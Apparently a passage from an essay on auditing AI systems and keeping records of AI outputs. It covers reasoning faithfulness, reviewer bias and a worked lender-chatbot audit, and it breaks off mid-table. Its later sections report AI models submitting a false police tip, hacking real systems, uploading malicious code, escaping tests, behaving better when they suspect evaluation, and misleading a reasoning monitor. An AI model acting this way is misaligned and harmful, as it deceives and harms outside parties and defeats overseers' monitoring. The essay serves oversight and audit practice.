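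These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the grader accepted looser acknowledgements, and the model itself may have changed. A different grading method raised the overall rate in the same study from 69.7% to 82.6%. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites the objection that reasoning may omit a hint because the model had limited room to write, which would make the reasoning incomplete but not unfaithful. The distinction matters to researchers, but in either case an auditor would not learn of the finance director's influence from the reasoning.

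Which text the user sees also matters. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, but they can't explain a gap this large. A firm that follows the FRC's suggestion should therefore show auditors the reasoning, because the final answer is much less likely to mention the hint.

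*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary test questions, without planted hints. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each answer with different reasoning. A surveyor could test for this by asking whether the front wall is older than the extension and then, in a new conversation, whether the extension is older than the front wall. If the LLM says yes both times and argues well for each, its answers did not come from those arguments.

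*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that a model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. A twelve-step rent calculation is therefore probably a better guide to how the model reached its answer than a paragraph on why a wall looks sound. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises research showing that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, though still far from perfect.

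Even perfectly faithful reasoning can lead to a wrong answer, so an answer that matches the model's reasoning still needs checking. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness across several models and sets of questions. It did find that models tended to be less certain of final answers that were less faithful to the reasoning, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. A mismatch between the reasoning and the answer is thus a good reason to check further.

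### Reviewers who accept wrong outputs

The best-known danger in human review is automation bias. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Readers' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
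|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers made up the suggestions, and users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar effect in a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

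The same review reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify, which is a problem for open-ended tools. For example, a surveyor would have to return to the house to verify "no signs of movement in the walls", and so is most tempted to accept that sentence, even though it most needs checking.

Auditors may be less sceptical of a tool that someone else set up. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* describes an experiment in which auditors used data analysis that contained a warning sign of fraud. Of those who had developed the analysis, 54% said that it needed more work and raised it with their supervisor or the company's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. Central certification, which the FRC encourages for good reasons, means that most auditors use tools that someone else set up. A firm may need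 to offset any loss of scepticism, perhaps by having each team set some of the expectations that the tool uses for its own client before seeing the results.

### Reviewers who reject right ones

Reviewers can also trust a tool too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found it among auditors. An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the details. The researchers told 170 audit seniors that evidence from their own firm indicated a bank had set aside too little for bad loans. The evidence was identical except that some seniors believed it came from the firm's human specialists and others believed it came from the firm's AI system.

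When the bank had used a structured method based on market data, auditors who heard from human specialists proposed an average adjustment of 19.81, while those who heard from the AI system proposed 11.20. When the bank had relied more on its loan officers' judgement, the source of the warning made no clear difference. The auditors discounted the AI's warning mainly when the client's figures looked rigorous, although managers could manipulate the figures under either method. The result is somewhat fragile, because the difference between the two kinds of method was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included 29 people they had excluded for misremembering basic facts of the case.

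In two experiments, *Coping with Changing Skill Requirements* (2025) found that auditors who felt inadequate in digital skills discounted a specialist's advice more when it relied heavily on AI. Having them affirm their traditional audit skills reduced the effect.

A firm that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will miss the errors they introduce by rejecting correct outputs. If an LLM misreads 50 of 1,000 leases, and a reviewer corrects 30 of those but wrongly changes 4% of the 950 correct readings, the review removes 30 errors and adds 38. The firm ends up with 58 wrong readings, eight more than without review. Rechecking a sample of the reviewer's changes would show whether this is happening.

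### When AI help improves accuracy

People working with AI often do better than people working alone. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each 20 cases. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

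Other results from Spitzer and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that explanations help doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a diagnosis without the reasoning did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief remarks that came with it were correct. These rates rest on very few cases, since GPT-4 got only four of the 20 wrong with reasoning and five without. On the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

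Part of the gain probably came from the AI itself, which was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. But the group that saw the reasoning still did better in an analysis that allowed for this. The explanations may have worked by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. That would benefit patients, but a standard that requires explanations in order to catch errors needs evidence that they help people reject wrong outputs.

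The list of five diagnoses did worst in this respect. Radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was correct, even though the list offered four alternatives. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit, and more step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

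Other trials have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial found a modest gain. Today's models are right far more often than GPT-4, which should improve results for people who accept their answers but also gives reviewers less practice at recognising wrong ones.

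Professional firms may learn most from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which people fact-checked claims the AI was unsure about and the researchers varied what the AI showed them. Seeing the AI's judgements and explanations helped people most when the AI was right and harmed accuracy most when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve. Showing people only the evidence the AI had found worked better. When the AI's hidden judgement was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

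A surveying firm could apply this by having its software show the surveyor the photograph of the roof and ask for an opinion before revealing the LLM's sentence. The surveyor would then have an independent opinion to compare with the LLM's. This would take longer, so the firm might reserve it for the walls, the roof and other costly matters.

### What audit firms measure

Audit firms could learn from their own work whether their tools and reviews catch errors. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how Britain's six largest firms approve and monitor the technology their auditors use. All six tested tools before release, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result, but none formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. Firms that tracked use mostly counted the teams using their more popular tools, typically for licensing, though one firm compared usage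 with targets.

Such a firm may know that 300 teams ran its journal-testing tool last year, but not whether those teams found more misstatements than they would have without it. A usage target could do harm, since a team can meet it by running the tool and ignoring the output.

The firms' records of how they certified their tools also had gaps. Some firms had no documented policy for certification, and some older tools had never been through the formal process. Only two firms stated a tool's limitations on the certification form, while others relied on training and guidance to explain them. Some forms for tools built for a single audit were worded so loosely that completing them seemed optional. Most firms recertified a tool only after it changed, and generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice the change. One firm required recertification at least every three years.

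These findings describe the firms in the second quarter of 2024, when they used generative AI for chatbots and similar aids but not to carry out audit procedures. Practice may have improved since then, and the FRC reported that firms were already working on better monitoring.

A new tool's effect on quality is hard to measure because teams that choose it may differ from those that don't, for example by having larger clients or keener managers. A firm could avoid this problem by giving the tool to a random half of its teams for the first year and comparing what the two halves find. Serious misstatements are rare, so the firm would probably also need to plant errors in practice ledgers to have enough cases to compare.

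### Deloitte Australia's report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which applies to people who must meet certain obligations to keep their welfare payments. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cost A$440,000. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025), in the Australian Financial Review, reported that it contained three references to academic works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

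Neither Deloitte nor the department found the errors. In August, a welfare academic alerted a journalist, who contacted the department. According to correspondence released by DEWR (2025), the report cited a non-existent book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford on five pages. It also cited an article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a point about software design. The journalist noted that the real article criticises excessive conditions on welfare.

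The department had agreed to specific AI tools for one task, analysing computer code. In early September, Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR complained that Deloitte had apologised to it for poorly transcribed references without mentioning AI as the cause. Deloitte also acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. DEWR asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

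Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review of the report, and the firm's chief executive later apologised and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Deloitte (2025) does not identify the steps that staff skipped. After the review, the firm corrected the references and the case summary, and disclosed in the methods section the agreed use of AI. It maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. The review may have missed something, because DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page records further corrections in February 2026 without describing them.

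The audit documentation standards cover audits of accounts, so they would not have governed this job. But a file kept to the same standard would have let a reviewer find most of the errors. If the team had been required to save the relevant page of each source, it could not have done so for Crawford's book, which does not exist. If the file had held a copy of the judgment beside the LLM's summary, a reviewer could have searched the judgment for the quotation. Saved prompts would have shown that the team was using AI for more than the client had agreed to. The citation of Carney's article would have been harder to check, because the article exists and a reviewer would have had to read it to learn whether it supported the point.

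Records can catch a wrong output before the report goes out only if somebody opens the file by then. A hurried employee can also write "references checked" without checking any. That note would be false and would not help catch errors, though it would still identify who wrote it.

### Do records deter carelessness?

Defenders of record-keeping can argue that it has purposes besides catching errors. People who expect a stranger to read their reasons may take more care, and after a failure the record helps establish who was at fault. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* notes that firms and individual auditors remain just as accountable when they use AI. It is hard to hold them to account without a record of what they did.

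The Deloitte case supports the point about blame. DEWR cited the firm's breach of its own written policy as a reason for repayment, and without that policy the firm could more easily have called the errors an unlucky slip. But the case is also evidence against deterrence, because staff ignored the policy. It-daily reports that EY also withdrew a cybersecurity report, after GPTZero, which specialises in detecting AI-written text, found that more than 70% of the report's citations were wrong or invented. However, we can't tell from two failures how many others the fear of exposure prevented.

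Some experimental evidence suggests that supervision changes how auditors treat a tool. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes a study in which auditors' judgements depended partly on how sophisticated they believed a tool to be. The effect disappeared when a supervisor had voiced concern that auditors were overlooking signs of misstatement. This supports the idea that people take more care when they know what a reviewer is worried about. But the supervisor raised the concern before the auditors decided, whereas an inspector may not open a file until years later.

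A firm could test whether requiring signed reasons deters careless acceptance by giving 200 employees the same 100 AI outputs, ten of them wrong, and requiring a random half of the employees to write and sign a reason for accepting each one. If the employees who wrote reasons caught seven errors on average and the others caught four, the extra writing would probably be worth the time. The firm should also count how many correct outputs each group rejected, since employees who fear blame may refuse to rely on any output.

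## What would these duties require in an audit of a deployed AI system?

An auditor who tests an AI system also makes professional judgements, such as what counts as a wrong answer and how far the results apply to cases nobody tested. The standards for surveyors, financial auditors and forensic scientists do not govern this work. Most of the duties in those standards would still make sense for it, but some need altering because an AI system can change from one day to the next, or give different answers to the same question.

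Suppose a lender's website has an LLM chatbot that answers customers' questions about mortgages, fees and missed payments. The lender claims that fewer than 3% of conversations contain a serious error, and hires an auditor to test the claim.

### Scope and criteria

The duty to define the job applies unchanged to an AI audit. Just as an appraiser has to decide whether an AVM is reliable enough for one client's purpose, the chatbot's auditor has to state which use of the system is being audited and what standard it must meet.

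The choice of standard can greatly change an audit's result. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. Both figures may be right, but a reader who saw only the 90% would probably think that nine in ten answers were false.

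For the lender, the auditor might define a serious error as one that could cause a customer who acted on it to lose money, miss a deadline or lose a legal right. The auditor should write this definition down before testing starts, as the Forensic Science Regulator requires of laboratories. Otherwise, the auditor may be tempted to decide that the chatbot's most common mistake is not serious.

### Which system did the auditor test?

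Appraisers and financial auditors often record which version of a tool was used. An AI auditor also has to record the instructions, documents and safety filters used with an LLM, because the same LLM can behave differently when they change.

A test of seven chatbots before the November 2026 US elections led to a dispute over this point. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The error rate on these questions was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case Claude gave Michigan voter registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

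Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of the test through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software to a model. Some of Claude's main safeguards may therefore have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API with its answers on the website and found them comparable.

An outsider can't settle this from the two statements, but could with a good file. If the file records how the researchers obtained each answer, a reviewer can recalculate Claude's error rate using only the website answers. If it also includes the separate comparison, the reviewer can judge what "comparable" means. Two channels might have similar overall error rates but differ on registration deadlines.

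Meta made much the same objection in 2024, after election officials and researchers tested its Llama 2 model. They had queried five models through APIs, a method that the Associated Press' *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) described as an inexact representation of ordinary use. Meta pointed out that Llama 2 was a model for developers. When the company gave the same questions to Meta AI, its product for the public, most answers directed users to official sources, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. Meta's retest is weak evidence without the full answers, but its distinction between the developer model and the public product is fair.

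An auditor who wants to know what businesses get when they build on a model should test it through its API. But the lender's customers use the LLM only through the lender's website, with the lender's instructions and filters, so an auditor of the lender's system should test it there.

Anthropic and OpenAI left a more useful record of the set-up when they tested each other's models in 2025. In its account, Anthropic names the models and explains that the tests used APIs instead of the finished products and that both companies relaxed some outside safety filters. It left out OpenAI's o3-pro because Anthropic's own tools did not work well with that model. These details show that the results do not describe what an ordinary ChatGPT user would have experienced.

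### Questions, answers and samples

The chatbot's auditor has to keep the complete questions and answers, because it may be impossible to produce them again. A financial auditor who tests an invoice, by contrast, can often record its number and leave the invoice with the company.

The record should cover whole conversations, because an auditor who records only the first reply can miss what a system does when a user asks again. NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York elections, and all five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again for a quick list, every chatbot except Google's Gemini supplied one.

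Customers' conversations with the chatbot contain names, debts and sometimes medical reasons for missing a payment. The auditor can remove identifying details from the copies on file and have the lender keep the originals under restricted access. Removing too much can hide errors, since a reviewer may need the date of a missed payment to see that the chatbot gave the wrong deadline.

Random selection is as important here as in a surveyor's dip samples, but it isn't enough on its own. Conversations about missed payments may be rare, so a simple random sample could contain only a few, although errors there can be the most expensive. The auditor should sample them separately. It also helps to ask planted questions with known answers, because the right answer to a real customer's question may depend on facts the customer never mentioned. The audit still needs real conversations, because the auditor's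 questions may be unlike anything customers type.

### Scoring, contrary evidence and confidence

The auditor of a chatbot has to write the scoring guide, whereas in an audit of accounts, accounting standards settle many questions about what is correct. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria rather than only check those a company has chosen. The audit file should contain the guide, each scorer's verdicts and the reasons for how disagreements were resolved.

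The duty to deal with contrary evidence applies unchanged. The American version, which also requires auditors to keep the evidence itself, suits this work better than the British one. If the auditor changes the scoring guide halfway through and the error rate falls from 6% to 2%, the auditor should keep both results on file.

Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors in an audit without gaining undue influence over its conclusions. The auditor should therefore record each objection, and the answer to it, in the file. A reviewer could then notice if the auditor had accepted every objection that helped the client.

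Conclusions need the same treatment when they change. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. It attributed this mainly to a faulty test setup, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. Both reports are public, so readers can see what changed and why.

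Financial auditors do not have to put a probability on their conclusions, but an AI auditor with a random sample usually can, as forensic scientists do when they have suitable data. With a sample of 800 conversations, the auditor can estimate the percentage that contain a common error. The same sample provides almost no information about an event that happens once in a million conversations. For such rare events, the auditor should follow the forensic rule for opinions without data, which is to explain the basis for the opinion in words and give no number.

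Finally, a named person has to answer for the conclusion. This duty applies unchanged to an audit of an AI system. Even if software chooses the sample, scores it and drafts the report, only a person can explain the decision to a regulator or lose a licence over it.

### A sample work file

The lender in this invented example had 48,000 chatbot conversations in October 2026. Of these, 45,600 were about ordinary matters and 2,400 were about missed payments. A short version of the file might look like this:

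| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Chatbot on the lender's public website, 1 to 31 October 2026. The telephone assistant and decisions on loans are outside the audit. |
| Criterion | The lender's claim that fewer than 3% of conversations contain a serious error, with the definition of "serious" attached. |
| Version and settings | Name and exact version of the LLM, the lender's instructions to it, the documents it could search, its filters and its other settings. The lender replaced the fee table on 14 October. |
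| Inputs and outputs | 800 complete customer conversations with dates and times. 120 planted questions, each asked once on the website and once through the API, with the full answers. |
| Sampling | Random selection of 600 ordinary conversations and 200 about missed payments. The selection program is attached. |
| Scoring | Two people scored every conversation separately. They disagreed on 19, and the lead auditor decided those. |
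| Results | Serious errors in 12 of 600 ordinary conversations (2%) and 16 of 200 about missed payments (8%). Wrong answers to 5 of 120 planted questions on the website and 14 of 120 through the API. |
| Contrary evidence | The scorers first recorded 30 serious errors. The lender disputed nine. The auditor withdrew two and kept seven, with reasons for each. |
| Limits | Conversations in English only. The conclusion lapses if the lender changes the LLM, its instructions or the fee table. |
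| Conclusion | Estimated rate of 2.3% overall. The auditor is 85% confident that the true rate was below 3%, and more than 99% confident that the rate for missed payments was above 3%. |
| Responsible person | Helen Marsh, lead auditor, who read all 30 disputed or confirmed errors and 50 conversations that the scorers had passed. |

The overall rate is not simply 28 errors divided by 800 conversations, which would be 3.5% and would contradict the lender's claim. The auditor deliberately took a large share of the conversations about missed payments, so each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

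0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 8% = 2.3%

The standard error of this estimate, its typical chance variation, is about 0.55 percentage points. The estimate is 0.7 points below the lender's limit, which would give about 90% confidence that the true value is within the limit if sampling were the only source of error. The auditor lowered this to 85% because the scorers may have missed some mistakes. That reduction is a judgement, so the file should explain it.

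The lender's claim is probably true, but the error rate is four times as high for customers who have missed a payment as for other customers. An honest report would give both figures equal prominence, though the lender may prefer to advertise the first.

The planted questions also show how much the configuration matters. An auditor using only the API would have found nearly 12% of answers wrong, compared with about 4% on the website. Suppose the chatbot got four questions wrong on both channels, ten only through the API and one only on the website. A split that uneven would rarely occur by chance, so the lender's instructions and filters are probably preventing errors. If someone later removes a filter to make the chatbot faster, the auditor's conclusion no longer holds.

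A file like this would pass the experienced-auditor test, even if the lender had replaced the LLM by the time somebody read it.

### The logs that EU law requires

The auditor could draw the sample only because the lender had kept its chatbot's conversations. The European Union's AI Act will require some record-keeping of this kind. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people notice when a system may be creating a risk or has changed substantially, and help its provider and user monitor it.

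High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or mark students' work, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot that only explains a lender's fees would probably not be high-risk, but it probably would be if it also scored loan applicants.

The Act lists the contents of the log in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For a credit-scoring system, the Act's general wording leaves open whether the log must contain the full text of every question and answer. An auditor would need that text, so a lender's log that satisfies the Act may not be enough for an audit.

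Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it in its work, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The period may have to be longer if the system's purpose requires it, and other laws, especially on data protection, may change it. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records they hold under financial services law.

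A six-month retention period is short for an annual audit. An auditor who arrives in January to examine the previous year may find no records from before July. The lender's contract with the auditor should therefore require a longer retention period or have the auditor collect a sample every quarter.

For uses such as credit scoring, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moves the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, an auditor of a European lender's credit-scoring system will mostly depend on the records the lender has chosen to keep.

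### Logs that nobody had read

Keeping logs does not ensure that anyone learns from them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude submitted a tip claiming that the sender remembered seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Claude's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

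AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. They also had a record of the tip, but according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), they found it in the site's tip records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them about it.

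*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes four categories of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. In one test, Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. A reader who saw "form completed" in the log would think the model had succeeded unless they compared the entry with those instructions.

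The more serious hacking incidents followed a similar course. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 stored test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. By the next day it had identified three incidents. Evidence of the earliest, from April, had been in storage for about three months, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

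Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Reviewing more transcripts would not have been enough by itself, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

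The first search also missed an incident because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set that turned out to have internet access. In August, Anthropic found this fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

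Finding the known cases again is a sensible check on a search, but four cases are few. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time:

0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

The auditor of the lender's chatbot could get stronger evidence by planting 60 invented conversations containing serious errors among the logs and counting how many the search finds. The auditor should also record in the file what the search looked for. Searching for web addresses would reveal that the chatbot had accessed the internet when it should not have, but not that it had quoted the wrong fee.

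Companies have mixed incentives to look for serious incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report an incident begin when the company knows about it, and that finding out can be very expensive. A company that never reads its logs may have less to report. An auditor should therefore ask how many logs the company reviewed and how it reviewed them, as well as how many incidents it found.

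### When the system changes after the audit

An AI system may change before a report on it appears. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI Overview repeated a false accusation against a Senate candidate when the disinformation monitor NewsGuard tested them. When AFP tested the tools later, after the claim had been widely debunked, they cited professional fact-checkers. Both results were accurate when the tests were run, and Google and Microsoft attributed the change to new information.

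Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one fails. They would periodically review things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, add extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and use automated tools to continuously monitor things that change fast.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort audits by how quickly their results go out of date. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because users discover new ways round its safeguards. Findings about logging and access controls stay valid longer, and findings about who may approve or stop a release stay valid longest. For the lender, the finding that staff read a random sample of conversations every week might remain true for a year,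 but the 2.3% error rate might be out of date within a month.

The October error rate of 2% may already have been out of date when the auditor calculated it. Suppose 250 of the 600 ordinary conversations, including nine of the 12 with errors, came before the lender replaced its fee table on 14 October. The error rate was then 3.6% before the change and about 0.9% afterwards. The October average is correct, but it does not describe the system well either before or after the change. The auditor can discover this only if the file records the dates of both the conversations and the change.

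If findings lapsed after every change, however, a chatbot that the lender adjusts weekly would almost never have a valid audit. A practical compromise is to ask the same 120 planted questions after each change. The website chatbot got five wrong the first time. If the auditor withdraws the conclusion whenever a later version gets 12 or more wrong, a system whose true error rate is still about 4% will cause a false alarm less than 1% of the time. But if the true rate doubles to about 8%, the check will detect the increase only about three times in ten. A longer list of questions would distinguish the two cases more reliably.

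The auditor also has to keep the questions secret, or a developer could correct only those 120 answers. But after the auditor has asked the questions on the lender's website a few times, they will be in the lender's logs. Replacing some of the questions each time reduces this problem but makes comparisons with earlier results less exact.

### When the system behaves differently under test

An LLM may behave better during a test, whereas a house's value does not change because a surveyor is inspecting it. According to Upstox, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was being evaluated and generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected that it was. The company called the effect moderate and argued that it could still learn about important problems through better tests, examination of the model's internal workings and evidence from pilot use.

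Awareness of a test can also make behaviour look worse. In the most serious of the hacking incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic later simulated the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful in a real system, or they might have persuaded themselves that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 apparently had. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, and regards building tests that represent behaviour in actual use as an unsolved research problem.

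An auditor of a deployed system has an advantage over a developer testing a model before release, because the system's ordinary conversations already exist. The lender's customers had their 800 conversations with no audit in mind. If the chatbot makes errors much less often on planted questions than in comparable customer conversations from the same week, the auditor should suspect that the chatbot, or the lender, recognised the test. Recognition is less likely if the auditor asks the planted questions from ordinary accounts, in customers' own wording.

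Anthropic's researchers used a more direct method. They returned to points in the original transcripts, changed the evidence the model could see and ran it again. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The chatbot's auditor could do something similar by asking 1,000 questions and adding "this is a compliance check" to a random half. If the chatbot got 3% of the labelled questions wrong and 8% of the unlabelled ones, the difference would be much too large to attribute to chance, and the auditor should report 8% as the error rate.

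Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because the model might not react to that sentence but still react to something subtler, such as 1,000 well-spelled questions arriving in one afternoon. Neither method gives much assurance about rare and deliberate misbehaviour, which may never appear in a month of logs, and the auditor has to list this among the limits.

### When the auditor relies on an AI grader

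Forum AI graded the chatbots' answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from experts in politics and foreign affairs. Anthropic responded that it would welcome reviewing the underlying data. The subject of any audit can reasonably ask for this, especially when software made the judgements, because the grader may be wrong in ways that neither the auditor nor the reader can see.

AI graders can also make the same mistakes as the systems they grade. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have caught the hacking incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The live monitors that block dangerous actions did reliably catch such behaviour. A grader of the lender's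 chatbot should therefore check each answer against the fee table, not against the chatbot's explanation of why the answer is correct.

The case for using graders is still strong. People could not have read 481 million transcripts, and a lender is unlikely to pay for people to read all 48,000 conversations. The auditor can use a grader if they document it in the file as another opaque tool, recording its version, its instructions and the results of testing it against human verdicts.

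The test has to include answers that the grader passed. Suppose it reads all 48,000 conversations and flags 1,500 as seriously wrong. People check 200 of those and agree about 100, which suggests that about 750 of the flagged conversations contain serious errors. If the auditor stopped there, the error rate would appear to be 1.6%. People then check 500 of the 46,500 conversations that the grader passed and find four serious errors, which suggests about 372 more:

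(750 + 372) / 48,000 ≈ 2.3%

On these figures, the grader missed a third of the errors. The 372 is a rough estimate because it is based on only four cases, so the auditor should spend any remaining time having more of the conversations the grader passed read. Whoever reads them should give a verdict before seeing the grader's.

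## Who would hold AI auditors to such duties?

In most places, anybody may offer AI audits, no inspector checks the files, and a careless auditor can keep taking work. Helen Marsh, the fictional auditor of the lender's chatbot, kept a thorough file, but no professional body could have punished her for keeping a poor one. By contrast, a firm that audits American public companies has to register with the PCAOB, which inspects its files and can penalise it, and RICS can discipline surveyors.

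### How much can an AI audit establish?

Brundage and colleagues want a profession of outside auditors for the companies that build the most capable AI. They call this work frontier AI auditing, where "frontier" covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. An auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. This would require deep but secure access to non-public information.

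The lender only uses someone else's model, so Marsh's audit falls outside this definition. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. That requirement is too strict for the lender's 3% claim, because 800 real conversations are good evidence of the chatbot's error rate whoever trained the LLM. The requirement is right for claims that an auditor cannot test from conversations, such as a promise that nobody has tampered with the model.

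They also want auditors to look at the whole company. An auditor might correctly find that a developer's public chatbot is well controlled and miss an internal version that has fewer safeguards and access to more of the company's systems. To show readers how far an audit went, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor still assumes |
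|---|---|---|---|---|
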